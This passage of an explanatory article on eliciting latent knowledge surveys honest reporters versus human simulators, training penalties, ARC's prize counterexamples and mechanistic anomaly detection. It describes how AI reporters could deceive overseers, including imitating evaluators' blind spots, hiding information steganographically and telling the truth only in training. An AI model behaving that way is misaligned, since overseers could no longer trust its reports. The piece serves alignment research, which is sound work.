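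Christiano and colleagues point out that two reporters that behave identically on the training set have identical loss, and that it isn't obvious which one gradient descent would find. (Gradient descent is the standard way to train a network, by changing its parameters in small steps that lower its loss.) More data of the same kind doesn't help, because both reporters give the same answer on any scan that the experts read correctly.

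Friedl and colleagues use code review as an example. A human engineer labels snippets of code as correct or incorrect, and an AI trains on the labels. The developers use only code simple enough for the engineer to judge without error, but they want the trained AI to review code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

| Code | Engineer's verdict | Honest reporter | Evaluation simulator |
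|---|---|---|---|
| Simple and working | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Simple, with an obvious fault | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Complicated, with a subtle fault | Correct | Incorrect | Correct |

The tie occurs because the developers leave the complicated code out of the training set. If they added it, the engineer's wrong labels would favour the evaluation simulator.

### When truthful and honest answers coincide

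Developers can't observe an agent's beliefs directly, so they can't reward honesty itself. They can only reward true answers where they know the truth. In Theorem 4.1, Friedl and colleagues show that honest and true answers coincide when the agent's observations determine the answer and the agent is capable enough to work it out.

Two football referees show why the theorem needs both conditions. The first relies on linesmen who are right about offside 99% of the time. When this referee repeats a wrong call, the referee is honest but not truthful, and nobody in that position could have done better. The second has linesmen who are never wrong, but falsely believes they took bribes. This referee has all the necessary information but still makes honest mistakes because of a bad world model.

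Let o be what the agent observes, P* the true probabilities, and P_A the probabilities in the agent's world model.

- Y is guessable if, for every o that can occur, there is one value y with P*(Y = y | o) = 1.
- The agent's regret, δ, is the expected reward it gives up by not following the best policy.
- Theorem: if Y is guessable, there is a threshold δ* such that any agent whose regret stays below δ* under every relevant change in circumstances gives the true value of Y a higher P_A than any other value, for every o that can occur.

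The proof uses a result by Richens and Everitt, who showed that an agent with low regret under a wide range of changes must have a nearly accurate world model. The error in P_A(Y = y | o) is at most a constant times δ. The true value has probability 1 and every other value has probability 0, so the agent ranks the true value first once its error is below one half. Like Theorem 5.1, the result covers almost all environments in which the best answer depends on the state of the world and answers affect only the reward.

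Rewarding correct answers generally encourages honesty, even when people can't always tell which answer is right, as long as somebody can check the answers. If a referee earns a reward for every call that an infallible video check confirms, the best strategy is to make whichever call seems most likely to be right, even though some calls will be wrong.

The difficulty is keeping a model honest when nobody can check its answers. Friedl and colleagues compare this with a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Bidders do best by bidding what the object is worth to them. This works because the auctioneer hands the object to the winner. ELK, however, calls for an agent that stays honest even on questions where honest answers bring no reward.

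### The impossibility theorem

Theorem 5.2 concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other circumstances. According to the theorem, a training strategy (an objective, a way of collecting data and a learning algorithm) may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent if the strategy is indifferent between agents that are equally capable in training.

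Formally, let S be the set of circumstances available for training, E the evaluator's verdict and D the agent's answer. The theorem assumes that:

- in every circumstance in S, the most likely value of Y given o is also the most likely value of E given o
- in at least one circumstance outside S, the two differ

Now compare two reward functions:

U = 1 if D is the most likely value of Y given o, otherwise 0

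Ũ = 1 if D = E, otherwise 0

Within S, exactly the same policies maximise both. An agent that maximises Ũ everywhere is therefore optimal throughout training, and an indifferent strategy may return it. In the circumstance outside S, this agent gives the evaluator's wrong answer even though its own world model favours the right one. Friedl and colleagues treat this as goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its abilities in new circumstances but pursues a goal its developers didn't intend.

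The formal condition on the evaluator compares only the most likely values, so it does not require flawless labelling. An engineer who checks simple code reliably but clicks the wrong button at random 5% of the time still meets it. The tie therefore holds even with ordinary noise in the labels.

The argument depends mainly on the premise that the training strategy is indifferent between all agents that perform perfectly in training. A strategy is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, training could return either one. The evaluation simulator performs perfectly in training, so it follows almost immediately that training may return it. The theorem gives no probability for this outcome, so "may" could mean half the time or one time in a billion.

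Real training procedures favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. A footnote by Christiano and colleagues describes a reporter that answers correctly unless the year is 2022, when it answers "banana". This reporter fits any dataset from before 2022 perfectly, so a procedure with no preference among solutions might return it. Christiano and colleagues set such reporters aside because they expect ordinary regularisation, which penalises or limits some solutions, to exclude them. Developers could hardly use machine learning if they could never rely on such preferences.

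The abstract of the 2026 paper claims more than the theorem supports. It states that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour can produce an honest agent with certainty. But a strategy can reward behaviour alone and still not be indifferent between agents that earn the same reward, because the learning algorithm may be more likely to produce one of them. The proof shows that the reward cannot separate these agents, so separating them requires something other than the reward.

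That leaves two kinds of approach open. Developers can use the model's internals, for example by penalising suspicious computations or by reading beliefs off its activations. Or they can study whether the inductive bias of training, its tendency to produce some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well, favours honesty. The definition of indifference refers to what developers know, so good enough evidence about inductive bias would also make the theorem inapplicable. Friedl and colleagues offer no solution, but they list experiments on generalisation and feedback from interpretability tools as future work.

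### Better labels and the reporters that defeat them

The tie would also break if the training set contained cases that fool the usual labeller but have correct labels from some other source. Christiano and colleagues tried three ways of producing such labels for the SmartVault. They played a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a situation in which it would produce a bad reporter. One plausible situation, even an unlikely one, defeats a method. They chose this strict standard because a method that works for human-level systems might fail soon afterwards, when there is little time to find another.

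A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the result using their knowledge of the plan. Suppose the camera has a hundred software weaknesses that a person could find. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that copies the observer gives a wrong answer in training, while the direct translator gives the right one.

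The reporter that defeats this method still reasons with human concepts, but more thoroughly than any observer. It checks for all hundred weaknesses and finds number 9. It will sometimes fail to detect a trick, but Christiano and colleagues argue that this happens only when the predictor has missed the trick too, in which case the direct translator also answers wrongly. The two reporters therefore again give the same answers. Their answers differ if the vault later corrupts the camera's memory by using a fact about transistors that no human knows. A human operator could have caused such an attack only by accident and would have been as surprised as the observer.

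AI assistants might teach people concepts they lack. Several proposals aim to make such assistants trustworthy by breaking hard tasks into pieces small enough for a person to check. In debate, AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. In iterated amplification, AI helpers answer the smaller questions that make up a larger one. Christiano and colleagues assume that these proposals work perfectly. Under that assumption, the operator can carry out and label attacks that rely on newly learned physics, and a reporter limited to the old human concepts gets them wrong.

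The bad reporter in this case uses the best human-understandable model of the world that the assistants could produce with the computation available. It answers every training question correctly but misses attacks that depend on anything beyond that model. The limit on computation matters because a solution to ELK is supposed to require only a little more than training the AI without it. Gradient descent may produce some kinds of knowledge with far less computation than any process that explains each step to people. For example, training a system that explains why a protein folds as it does might take much more computation than training a successor to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, that only predicts the shape. Christiano and colleagues argue only that such a gap is plausible.

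**Imitative generalisation.** The third method tries to give people the benefits of gradient descent directly. The aim, as *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* explains it, is for overseers to have access to everything their models know, since otherwise a model could propose plans that look good to them but turn out badly. The method searches for a change to people's picture of the world that would let them predict observations as well as possible. In a simple form, it looks for the change with the highest score:

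score = log(how probable people think the change is) + sum over past cases of log(probability people would give to what happened, if they adopted the change)

Testing every candidate change on real people would take far too long, so a trained model predicts how people would forecast after adopting each one. In the hospital, the best change might be the statement "patients with this pattern usually fall ill". Radiologists who adopted it would forecast patients' later records better, and they could then correctly label the atypical scans, which a reporter that imitates unaided radiologists would mislabel.

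Christiano and colleagues describe imitative generalisation as even more speculative than using AI assistants, but again assume for the sake of argument that it works as intended. The attempt still fails if the picture of the world that predicts best contains no tumours, diamonds or people.

### Ontology mismatch

An ontology, in this literature, is the set of concepts that a person or system uses to describe the world. An ontology mismatch arises when a model's concepts do not match human ones. Suppose a predictor represents a room as atoms and the forces between them. It forecasts the camera's picture very accurately, but a question about how many people are in the room relies on the concept of a person, which is not one of the concepts the predictor uses.

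The predictor models atoms and has no component that counts people, so a direct translator would have to group atoms into molecules and molecules into bodies, decide which bodies are living people, and check which of those are inside the walls. A human simulator would need only the predicted picture and a model of how a person counts the people in it. If two people are in view and a third is hiding behind a curtain, the direct translator answers "three" because the predictor's model includes the atoms of all three, while the human simulator answers "two" because a person looking at the picture would see only two.

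Such a mismatch also makes it unclear how to produce labels. An operator who adopts the atomic model through imitative generalisation can predict pictures but has no obvious way to use the model to answer questions about people. The search might instead keep a variable named "person" but change what it refers to. Christiano and colleagues consider that just as bad, or worse if nobody notices.

They leave open the possibility of a solution. If aliens simulating our universe gave us their code and a program that turns it into video, matching parts of the code to familiar things could be much quicker than discovering the code ourselves, which might take tens of thousands of years. The right match might also be obvious once we found it. But their argument lacks a description of how people would recognise the right match for any predictor they might receive. A simple search for a function that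 gives sensible-looking answers could return a human simulator, which is the original problem.

Christiano and colleagues call the task of finding the right match "ontology identification". They use physics as a convenient illustration but don't think it is the most likely source of trouble. A model might use higher-level concepts than ours, such as principles that predict how a society behaves without referring to individual people. They worry most about mismatches too messy to describe as a difference in level. They were unsure whether ontology identification made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty of ELK.

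In the 2026 theorems, an honest agent asked about Y can look up Y directly, so it doesn't need to translate. Theorem 5.2 therefore shows that the tie arises even without the difficulty of translation, which is a strength of the result. But the theorems don't show whether a complicated translation would make honesty less likely.

### Whether honesty is the natural generalisation

Many machine-learning researchers expect models to generalise from checkable questions to honest answers on the rest without special methods. Christiano reports in *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* that, over seven years of conversations, a large fraction of optimists about alignment expected to find some way to get this generalisation from sufficiently capable models. Suppose a model buys shares because it predicts a merger announcement. It already represents the merger, so reporting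 its prediction may be a simpler rule to learn than working out what a person would say.

But a model that trades shares may also have to predict what people say and do. If so, it already contains much of a human simulator and might have to build honest translation from scratch. Which rule is simpler depends on what the predictor has already learned and how closely its concepts match ours, so the argument needs evidence about particular models.

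Useful evidence would come from questions that the trainers couldn't have answered but where the model's behavior shows that it has the relevant knowledge. Christiano proposed an experiment with such questions in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, another post from 2021. A language model that has learned to predict English and French text answers questions in English about French sentences. Its trainers, who don't speak French, can check answers about grammar in a textbook and about word meanings in a dictionary, but they can't check answers about tone. The model must have learned something about tone, because it uses tone to predict the next word. Bilingual speakers, who take no part in training on tone, then judge whether its answers about it are right.

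The trainers could also reject answers that are obviously of the wrong type, such as a definition of the French word for "angry" when the question is whether an author is angry or sad. Christiano guessed that the experiment would fail without such plausibility checks and was more likely to work with them, putting the chance of a strong positive result at perhaps 50%.

In the comments on *experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, one reader put the chance of a negative result above 80%. The reader argued that training for plausible answers produces plausible answers, and that a model could be coherent and often wrong. Christiano replied that coherence takes a lot of work, so as the checks become stricter, telling the truth may become the easiest way to pass them all. They agreed that a negative result would not count against a different hope, that AI assistance will let people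 check the answers to all but a very few questions.

A success could also be misleading, because the text a language model learns from contains many honest answers about French and few convincing fakes, which might make honesty unusually easy to learn. Christiano therefore suggested trying games such as Go or StarCraft, where a model could learn to play well without reading human explanations and would then have to explain the position.

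Experiments on easy-to-hard generalisation, in which a model trains on easy questions and then answers hard ones, come closest to the case of correct labels. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* that such a model gets no supervision on the hard questions, whereas a model in weak-to-strong experiments gets unreliable supervision on them. Early results were encouraging. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) found that training on easy questions often gave a model 70% to 100% of the benefit of training on hard ones. For a model that scored 60% on hard questions without supervision and 80% after training on hard questions, a benefit in that range would mean scoring between 74% and 80% after training on easy ones. The benefit could shrink when the gap in difficulty became large, and the researchers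 couldn't rule out that the models had memorised some of the hard answers.

A finer-grained study was less encouraging. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, used the results of thousands of language models to rate the difficulty of questions in six benchmarks. Their rating method, borrowed from educational testing, gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty β:

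P(correct answer) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

The researchers sorted each benchmark into ten equal groups by difficulty, trained models on one group at a time and tested them on the other nine. Accuracy improved most on groups close in difficulty to the training group and less on those further away, where it sometimes fell below its level before this training. These drops occurred both from easier to harder questions and from harder to easier ones. On one benchmark, for instance, models trained on the hardest questions became worse at the easy ones. The pattern held for seven models, all far smaller than the leading systems of 2026.

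Neither study can show whether a model has become a human simulator. Both used questions whose correct answers people already knew, because otherwise nobody could have scored the results. A reporter that imitates a competent expert would do as well on those questions as an honest reporter. How hard a question is for models is also a poor guide to whether people can check the answer. Kordi and colleagues found that their ratings of difficulty for models had little correlation with most human measures, such as school grade.

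*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes influencing generalisation through the training data. Each training example includes a description of how reliable its evaluator is, and in deployment the developers describe an ideal evaluator. In one experiment, a model judged whether a user's one-digit addition was correct. Rejecting a wrong sum earned a reward of 1, and accepting it earned s, a number between 0.5 and 1.5 that was conveyed in the description. With a description corresponding to s = 0, the model accepted 22% of wrong sums on average, compared with 48% for a model trained without descriptions. The improvement appeared in six of nine training runs, which differed only in their random starting points.

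This was a fairly easy test of generalisation. Whenever s was below 1, the reward in training already favoured rejecting wrong sums, so the model had to extend a pattern it had seen. In harder domains, the method might produce a reporter that predicts the verdict of an ideal evaluator imagined by people, one that has human concepts and blind spots.

*Generalization Analogies* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) gives more direct evidence about which of two behaviours a model learns when both fit the training data equally well. The paper introduces 69 pairs of training and test conditions for studying reward models, which score other models' answers. By default, the reward models learned to favour answers that sounded like the kinds of people who write on the internet, rather than to judge whether an answer followed the instructions. Techniques that used the reward models' internal representations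 generalised better than ordinary fine-tuning, but still often failed to distinguish following instructions from other behaviours that accompanied it in training.

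## Training penalties meant to favour the honest reporter

Two reporters can give the same answers on every training example and still compute them differently. Developers can try to favour one of them by adding a regulariser to the training loss, which is a penalty on some property of the reporter other than its mistakes:

total = (loss on the labelled questions) + λ × (penalty)

λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. If the labels contain no errors, the direct translator and the human simulator do equally well on the first term, so training should favour the one with the smaller penalty. Christiano and colleagues looked for a penalty that would always be smaller for the direct translator. They tried five in their builder-breaker game and found a counterexample to each, though some counterexamples need much stronger assumptions than others.

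### Complexity

A human simulator must contain a full model of how people understand the world, because it reasons from a video to its causes as a person would. A direct translator only has to specify how the predictor represents the things people ask about, which might be simpler. Developers could therefore penalise the reporter's complexity, for example by adding the sum of its squared parameters to the training loss. They could also train a separate reporter for a single question, such as whether there is a diamond in the room. A translator for that question needs very few concepts, but a simulator still needs the full human model.

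The counterexample is a very large predictor. The length of the human simulator depends only on the human model, which stays the same size as the predictor grows, but the translator can keep getting longer. Counting the people in a room takes a fairly simple function if the predictor represents solid bodies, a longer one if it represents molecules, and an even longer one if it represents atoms or fields.

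In the Game of Life example, the predictor models individual cells, while people see only block counts. People recognise seven kinds of object, including D, which has size 5 and moves diagonally, and E, which has size 13 and moves in a straight line along the grid at twice the speed. They also know that "active" regions grow and shrink at random and emit a D on about 2% of steps. The human simulator needs these rules to say whether there is a D at some location. To answer the same question, the direct translator needs the exact pattern of cells that makes up a D, so that it can look for that pattern in the predictor's grid.

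Now suppose people name objects made of more and more cells. A glider, the standard five-cell pattern that travels diagonally, fits in a 3 by 3 square, so nine bits can describe it, one for each cell. An object that fills a 1,000 by 1,000 square could need a million bits if its pattern has no regularities. The human rule "has size n and moves diagonally" grows by only the few extra digits in n. Christiano and colleagues argue that the translator's description grows in proportion to the number of cells while the human rules grow more slowly, so imitation eventually has the shorter description. The same can happen with computing time, since the translator must check every cell.

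An earlier write-up of the example, *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, describes an attack that an imitator could miss. People protect something behind thick walls of "still life", patterns that never change. An attacker converts part of a wall into "soup", a churning mass of cells, but makes the soup regulate its own number of live cells so that the block counts look the same as before. A human simulator therefore reports that the wall is intact.

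A penalty on complexity would still succeed if human concepts had short descriptions in the predictor's terms. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible that translation was already complicated for the neural networks of 2021, but they had not measured how long either reporter would be.

### Computation time

To answer even one question, a human simulator has to work through the explanations a person would consider for the whole video. A direct translator may be able to look up the answer, because the predictor has already done the reasoning. This suggests penalising the reporter for the time it takes.

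This approach can also fail when the predictor is large. If the predictor has 10¹³ nodes, the answer to a simple question may depend on so many of them that reading them all takes longer than reasoning as a human would. This counterexample requires the human reasoning to be fairly easy, which it isn't always. Working out a message from its encrypted form, for instance, could take impossibly long. But the predictor probably couldn't solve that problem either, in which case the direct translator would have no answer to look up and therefore no advantage.

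For the penalty to work, the training set would need problems that are slow to solve with human concepts but that the predictor has already solved while making its forecast. People would also need another way to know the right answers, such as having set up the situation themselves. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out such a dataset and considered this approach much more promising than their attempts to find better labels.

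### Reliance on late results

The predictor computes the predicted video last. A human simulator needs that video, while a direct translator can use facts about the diamond that the predictor worked out earlier. Developers could therefore penalise the reporter for the total computation the predictor must do to produce the activations the reporter reads. They would also have to penalise the reporter's own computation, since otherwise it could read only the predictor's inputs and redo the predictor's work itself.

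Suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera and leaves with the diamond, and the screen rips much later. A direct translator can answer "no diamond" as soon as the predictor has computed the theft. A human simulator has to wait until the predictor has computed whether the screen will rip, because that determines what people will believe.

The breaker replies with a case in which people's beliefs are settled before the facts are. A careful robber first makes the camera permanently show a safe diamond, then steals the real one only if nobody can find out. Once the predictor has inferred the tampering, it can establish that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the robber will take it. A reporter can save computation by answering "the diamond is safe" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond will stay or that people will think it has stayed. If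 this shortcut ever saves time in training without causing an error, training can favour it, and the reporter will then answer that the diamond is safe even when the careful robber has stolen it.

The penalty could still work if the shortcut never helped on the training cases. Even if it did help, the reporter might contain a working direct translator alongside its shortcuts. Christiano and colleagues suggest that people with AI assistance could learn the translator and the shortcuts as separate pieces, then drop the shortcuts when they want real answers. They give less than a 50% chance of improving the penalties enough that flawed reporters typically contain a translator.

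### Fitting too many predictors

A direct translator is specific to one predictor. To find out whether there is a diamond in the room, it might test whether the 38th and 187th nodes are equal, which would be meaningless in another predictor. A human simulator reads only the nodes for the video, so its answers would still make sense if everything else in the predictor changed.

The penalty is the logarithm of the number of predictors with which the reporter gives plausible answers. Developers would combine it with a penalty on complexity. Counting predictors directly is impossible, so the proposed algorithm searches for a simpler predictor with which the reporter still gives plausible answers. The more the algorithm can simplify the predictor, the larger the penalty.

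This makes sense as a way to measure the combined length of the predictor and the reporter. Suppose a predictor takes 1,000 bits to describe, and only eight predictors of that length fit the direct translator. Given the translator, three bits are enough to identify the real one, which saves 997 bits. If 2⁹⁰⁰ predictors fit the human simulator, identifying the real one takes 900 bits, which saves only 100. The direct translator could then be almost 897 bits longer than the human simulator and still give the shorter total.

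A human simulator can avoid this penalty by storing a copy of the predictor's description, checking the predictor against it, and giving nonsense answers if they differ. It then works with only one predictor, and its length grows by the length of the copy. The penalty therefore fails if the translator is longer than the simulator by more than the length of the predictor's description. In the Game of Life, a few short rules govern a huge number of cells, so the copy could be short while the translator needs a million bits. The predictor must also describe which starting positions are likely, which could make the copy much longer. Christiano and colleagues doubted that this extra length would save the method but didn't consider the question completely settled.

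They saw significant promise in this penalty when the reporter is much simpler than the predictor, which they thought was the typical case. A neural network with billions of separately learned parameters may be closer to that case than to the Game of Life.

### The two-headed proposal

Earlier in 2021, Christiano had tried to exploit a similar saving for models that have to predict people anyway. Such a model already contains a description of how people use language. An honest reporter adds a second account of what words mean, and a preference for simplicity counts against this duplication.

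Christiano proposed a model with one world model and two output "heads", one for honest answers and one for predicted human answers. An idealised training procedure would choose the parameters in two stages. The first fixes both heads and part of the world model. The second fills in the rest of the world model, including the people, and starts again whenever the two heads disagree on the training questions. If the honest head already specifies what words mean, requiring agreement forces the people in the world model to use words in the same way, so their use of language needs no additional description.

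Christiano illustrated this with a world model of a trillion bits. The table shows the bits each option needs beyond that.

| | Imitation only | Honest answers only | Two heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest head | – | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Imitating head | 1,000 | – | 1,000 |
| Saved by requiring agreement | – | – | −10,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |

If only one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ randomly chosen models of people would use language correctly, the saving is 10,000 bits, and the two-headed model takes as many bits to specify as pure imitation. Christiano planned to break the tie with labels from a more careful process that could catch the mistakes of a simpler one.

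Evan Hubinger, who worked on the proposal with Christiano, described many problems with it in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021). One is that the saving depends on the model putting its description of people in the second stage, but a preference for simplicity might favour some other division. Hubinger thought a network that could grow during training, with a penalty proportional to its size, might avoid this problem.

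A harder problem is that a dishonest model could leave its whole world model to the second stage and use the agreement check to require logical consistency, which would also save bits. An honest model could require both consistency and agreement, but the savings might overlap, so agreement might no longer save enough bits to offset those needed to specify the honest head. A dishonest model could instead use the check to require that its world model predict one part of each training input from another. That could determine most of the world model, including how people use language, so that requiring agreement would save no further bits. Hubinger considered this essentially fatal to the original proposal.

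Checking agreement on all possible inputs, not only on the training data, would make it harder to exploit the check in this way. But people would answer questions about many of those inputs wrongly, so the model needs a rule for when the two heads should agree. If that rule depends on what the people in the world model understand, the model can describe people who understand nothing, and the heads never have to agree. Hubinger called this the "rocks for brains" problem and thought it basically fatal to the revised version. A rule that picked out basic facts without referring to people might solve this problem. The model could also make agreement easier by describing people who never face complicated situations, such as living for a million years.

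Hubinger assumes that training finds the simplest model that fits the data and that this model divides neatly into a world model, logical deduction and translation. The analysis shows that the claimed saving is unreliable under those assumptions, but not how a real network would divide its parameters.

### Inconsistent answers

A human simulator's answers may look plausible one at a time but form an odd pattern across many situations. For example, tampering might occur in two nearly identical situations but be obvious in only one. If the reporter mentions the tampering only when it is obvious, people might suspect that the reporter is describing what they can see.

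Christiano and colleagues give a numerical version, using their example of action sequences whose memory accesses can corrupt the camera picture. For these sequences, the video shows a diamond about half the time. Whenever it does, the human simulator assigns equal probability to tampering and to a successful defence.

| Probability over all such sequences | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|
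| Tampering | 25% | 49% |
| Diamond safe | 25% | 1% |
| Both | 0.5% | 0.5% |

If tampering and a safe diamond were unrelated, the human simulator would report both about 6% of the time (25% of 25%). It reports both far less often, because each explanation makes the other unnecessary. The direct translator's figures show no such discrepancy. People could notice the difference without understanding what the memory accesses do. The penalty would be a human rating of how implausible the reporter's answers are when tallied over many sampled situations.

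A dishonest reporter could start with the human simulator's answers and adjust them to hide these correlations. It would need to know where human expectations are wrong, and finding out from the predictor could take a lot of computation. But an intermediate model only twice the size of the human model might be enough to find enough of the errors. If the predictor is a trillion times larger than the human model, using the intermediate model many times could still take much less computation than translating honestly. Christiano and colleagues note that such a reporter could even look more consistent than the direct translator.

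Some translations are consistent for trivial reasons. In the Game of Life, one natural test checks whether translating a state and then applying the human rules gives the same result as letting the cells evolve and then translating. *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* points out that a translation which turns every state into an empty grid passes, since an empty grid stays empty. Labelled questions would rule out that translation, but a false account could still fit both the labels and the test.

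This penalty works only if faking consistency takes more computation than answering honestly. That might happen if the checker picks groups of situations at random, because the reporter wouldn't know which other answers its current one had to match. Christiano and colleagues compare this to a result from complexity theory that two provers who can't communicate can convince a weak checker of far more than a single prover can. Like witnesses questioned separately, the two provers would struggle to keep a false story consistent. The researchers describe their own argument against the penalty as very far from watertight.

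If Christiano and colleagues had to deal with a powerful model at short notice, they would train many reporters with different penalties and data, and reject any plan if even one reporter reported tampering. A human simulator wouldn't normally report tampering that people couldn't detect, so a single unexpected report would deserve more weight than reassurance from the others. This reasoning fails if training rewards reporters for alarming answers or for disagreeing with one another. Christiano and colleagues also expected the approach to fail for large models that search or learn internally.

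### The 2022 prize

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited outsiders to propose solutions. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. ARC awarded prizes to proposals that survived all the counterexamples it had published, but then described new counterexamples that defeated them.

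Some entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state, since a human simulator's answers depend only on the observations. But a reporter can use the predictor's state as a random seed to choose among the worlds a person would consider possible after seeing the video. If a person would give the diamond a 50% chance of being there, this reporter answers "yes" about half the time. Its answers vary enough to satisfy the reward but contain no information about the diamond beyond what the video provides.

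Sixteen of the winning entries suggested making the reporter useful to another AI, for example by training a second model to reconstruct the predictor's state from the reporter's answers. Random answers would be hard for the second model to use, but the reporter could hide information in its choice of words (steganography). Limiting the reporter to short answers and checking them for consistency would make this harder. ARC's counterexample is a reporter that hides the information in its answers about facts people can't check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. It could even use its answer about tampering as part of the code.

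Sam Marks proposed penalising sudden changes in a reporter's answers. For example, a thief might put up a fake screen faster in each of a series of robberies, until the screen goes up between two frames of the video. The human simulator's answer then switches from "stolen" to "safe", although the world has hardly changed since the previous robbery, while the direct translator's answer stays "stolen". However, it is hard to measure how much the world has changed. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, adding the word "not" barely changes its state but may reverse the facts it describes, so an honest reporter's answers would also have to change suddenly.

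Three winning entries involved training reporters for a series of gradually stronger predictors and penalising only the change from each reporter to the next. Honest translation may be the simplest option for a weak predictor, and small updates might then preserve it. According to the Alignment Research Center, many machine-learning researchers have a similar hope for training in general. But a predictor may start forecasting in an entirely new way, such as by tracking cells as well as objects in the Game of Life. An honest reporter would then need a new translator for the cells, even while the predictor gave them little weight. Adding a human simulator for that part could be simpler, so the reporter might report some of the predictor's knowledge honestly and imitate human answers about the rest.

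ARC found counterexamples to several other kinds of proposal:

| Proposal | Reporter that defeats it |
|---|---|
| Penalise a reporter if another model can use its internals to predict human behaviour | A human simulator with internals so scrambled that no other model can easily use them |
| Let the reporter read only a few of the predictor's activations | One that reads whichever few activations settle what people will believe |
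| Compress the predictor's state until nobody can reconstruct the video from it | One that works from a compressed record of what a person would conclude |
| Change the predictor's state so that one answer changes, then check whether the other answers still make sense | One that treats the change as a coded instruction and simulates a person who believes the new answer |
| Let the predictor pass some of its work to a system that reasons with human concepts | One that describes an imaginary world containing a computer that does the predictor's calculations |

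Most proposals explored approaches that ARC had already considered, and ARC was surprised by how much the proposals converged. This suggests that simple penalties were not an overlooked solution, though all entrants had read the same account of the problem and faced the same worst-case standard.

### ARC's work since the prize

The idea that most excited Christiano and colleagues in 2021 was to examine why a reporter's answers are consistent. For example, people expect a diamond that is in the room after ten minutes to still be there after eleven. The predictor might have a neuron for each of these facts and a strong connection between them. A direct translator's answers would be consistent because of that connection, while a human simulator's would be consistent because it searches for stories that people find consistent. A penalty that compared these reasons might be hard to evade, but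 Christiano and colleagues had no good definition of a "reason" and no settled plan for using one.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) still has a related aim, mechanistic anomaly detection. If developers understood why a model normally does well, they might be able to detect when it does well for a different reason, such as when the camera shows a diamond because somebody has hacked it. An ARC researcher writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that nobody has turned this hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that it is "mostly on the back burner". ARC is concentrating on the earlier step of explaining why models do well.

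The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a shift to the more specific goal of understanding a network's outputs better than one could by running it on random inputs. ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that every type of network has a "mechanistic" estimation method that does at least as well as sampling on average over random networks of that type. ARC has not fully defined "mechanistic", but such a method must never assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour.

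The 2026 overview illustrates this with whole numbers. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score of all numbers up to 2³⁰ (about a billion). If the scores of 1,000 examined numbers add up to 40, sampling gives an estimate of 40/1,000, or 0.04, because it assumes the other numbers are similar. The mechanistic method starts from an argument that the two scores should be about equally common and that one number's score gives no information about another's. It therefore counts the unexamined numbers as zero and estimates 40/2³⁰, or nearly zero. If the argument proved wrong, ARC would look for a better one to add to the method.

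In ELK, sampling answers to the training questions can't distinguish a human simulator from a direct translator. Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026) gives the example of a model that tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. An explanation of why its answers are accurate in training could predict that they will become inaccurate elsewhere. ARC hopes to turn such predictions into a better training loss.

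The best results so far from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) concern simple networks with random parameters. One algorithm estimates such a network's average output more efficiently than sampling does, and ARC has launched a public contest with AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning competitions, to improve on its methods. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's research, also reports that methods using a network's internals can beat simple sampling. Trained networks are harder because training gives them structure that an estimator must take into account. According to the 2026 overview, ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial case of this kind. The overview also discusses the problem of scrambled internals. If somebody could hide an algorithm completely inside a network's parameters, studying the finished network would reveal only its behaviour, so ARC plans to record structure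 as it appears during training.

Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, describes the programme as two bets. The first is that every surprising behaviour of a computation has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation for a network's behaviour isn't much harder than training the network, which he thinks is less likely than not. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete, and thinks a failure could become clear within 6 to 12 months. ARC doesn't yet have a penalty that reliably separates an honest reporter from a human simulator.

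### What the counterexamples establish

The counterexamples show that none of these penalties is guaranteed to work for every predictor, but proving that a solution is impossible would require showing that every training method fails. Christiano and colleagues wrote in 2021 that it was no longer clear whether there was any fundamental difficulty, and that no known counterexample cleanly captured one. The theorem by Friedl and colleagues doesn't settle the question either, because it assumes the indifference that a penalty on internal computation is meant to remove.

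The counterexamples also depend on different assumptions. Penalties on complexity and computation time work poorly when the predictor is very large, whereas the penalty for fitting too many predictors fails when the predictor has a short description. The Game of Life example has both properties, but an ordinary trained network might not. A combination of penalties might therefore work on the networks developers build, even though each penalty has a counterexample. Christiano and colleagues didn't estimate how often their counterexamples would arise, so this needs testing on trained networks.

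## Inferring the facts that explain what experts say

Developers can change what the labels mean, as an alternative to using training penalties to try to change what a model learns from them. For example, they can record that a radiologist wrote "no disease" for a scan, instead of recording "no disease" as the right answer. The new label is true even if the radiologist was wrong. The model then has to infer the facts about the patient and the radiologist that best explain the report.

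Bayes' rule shows what this achieves:

P(disease | scan, report) ∝ P(disease | scan) × P(report | disease, scan)

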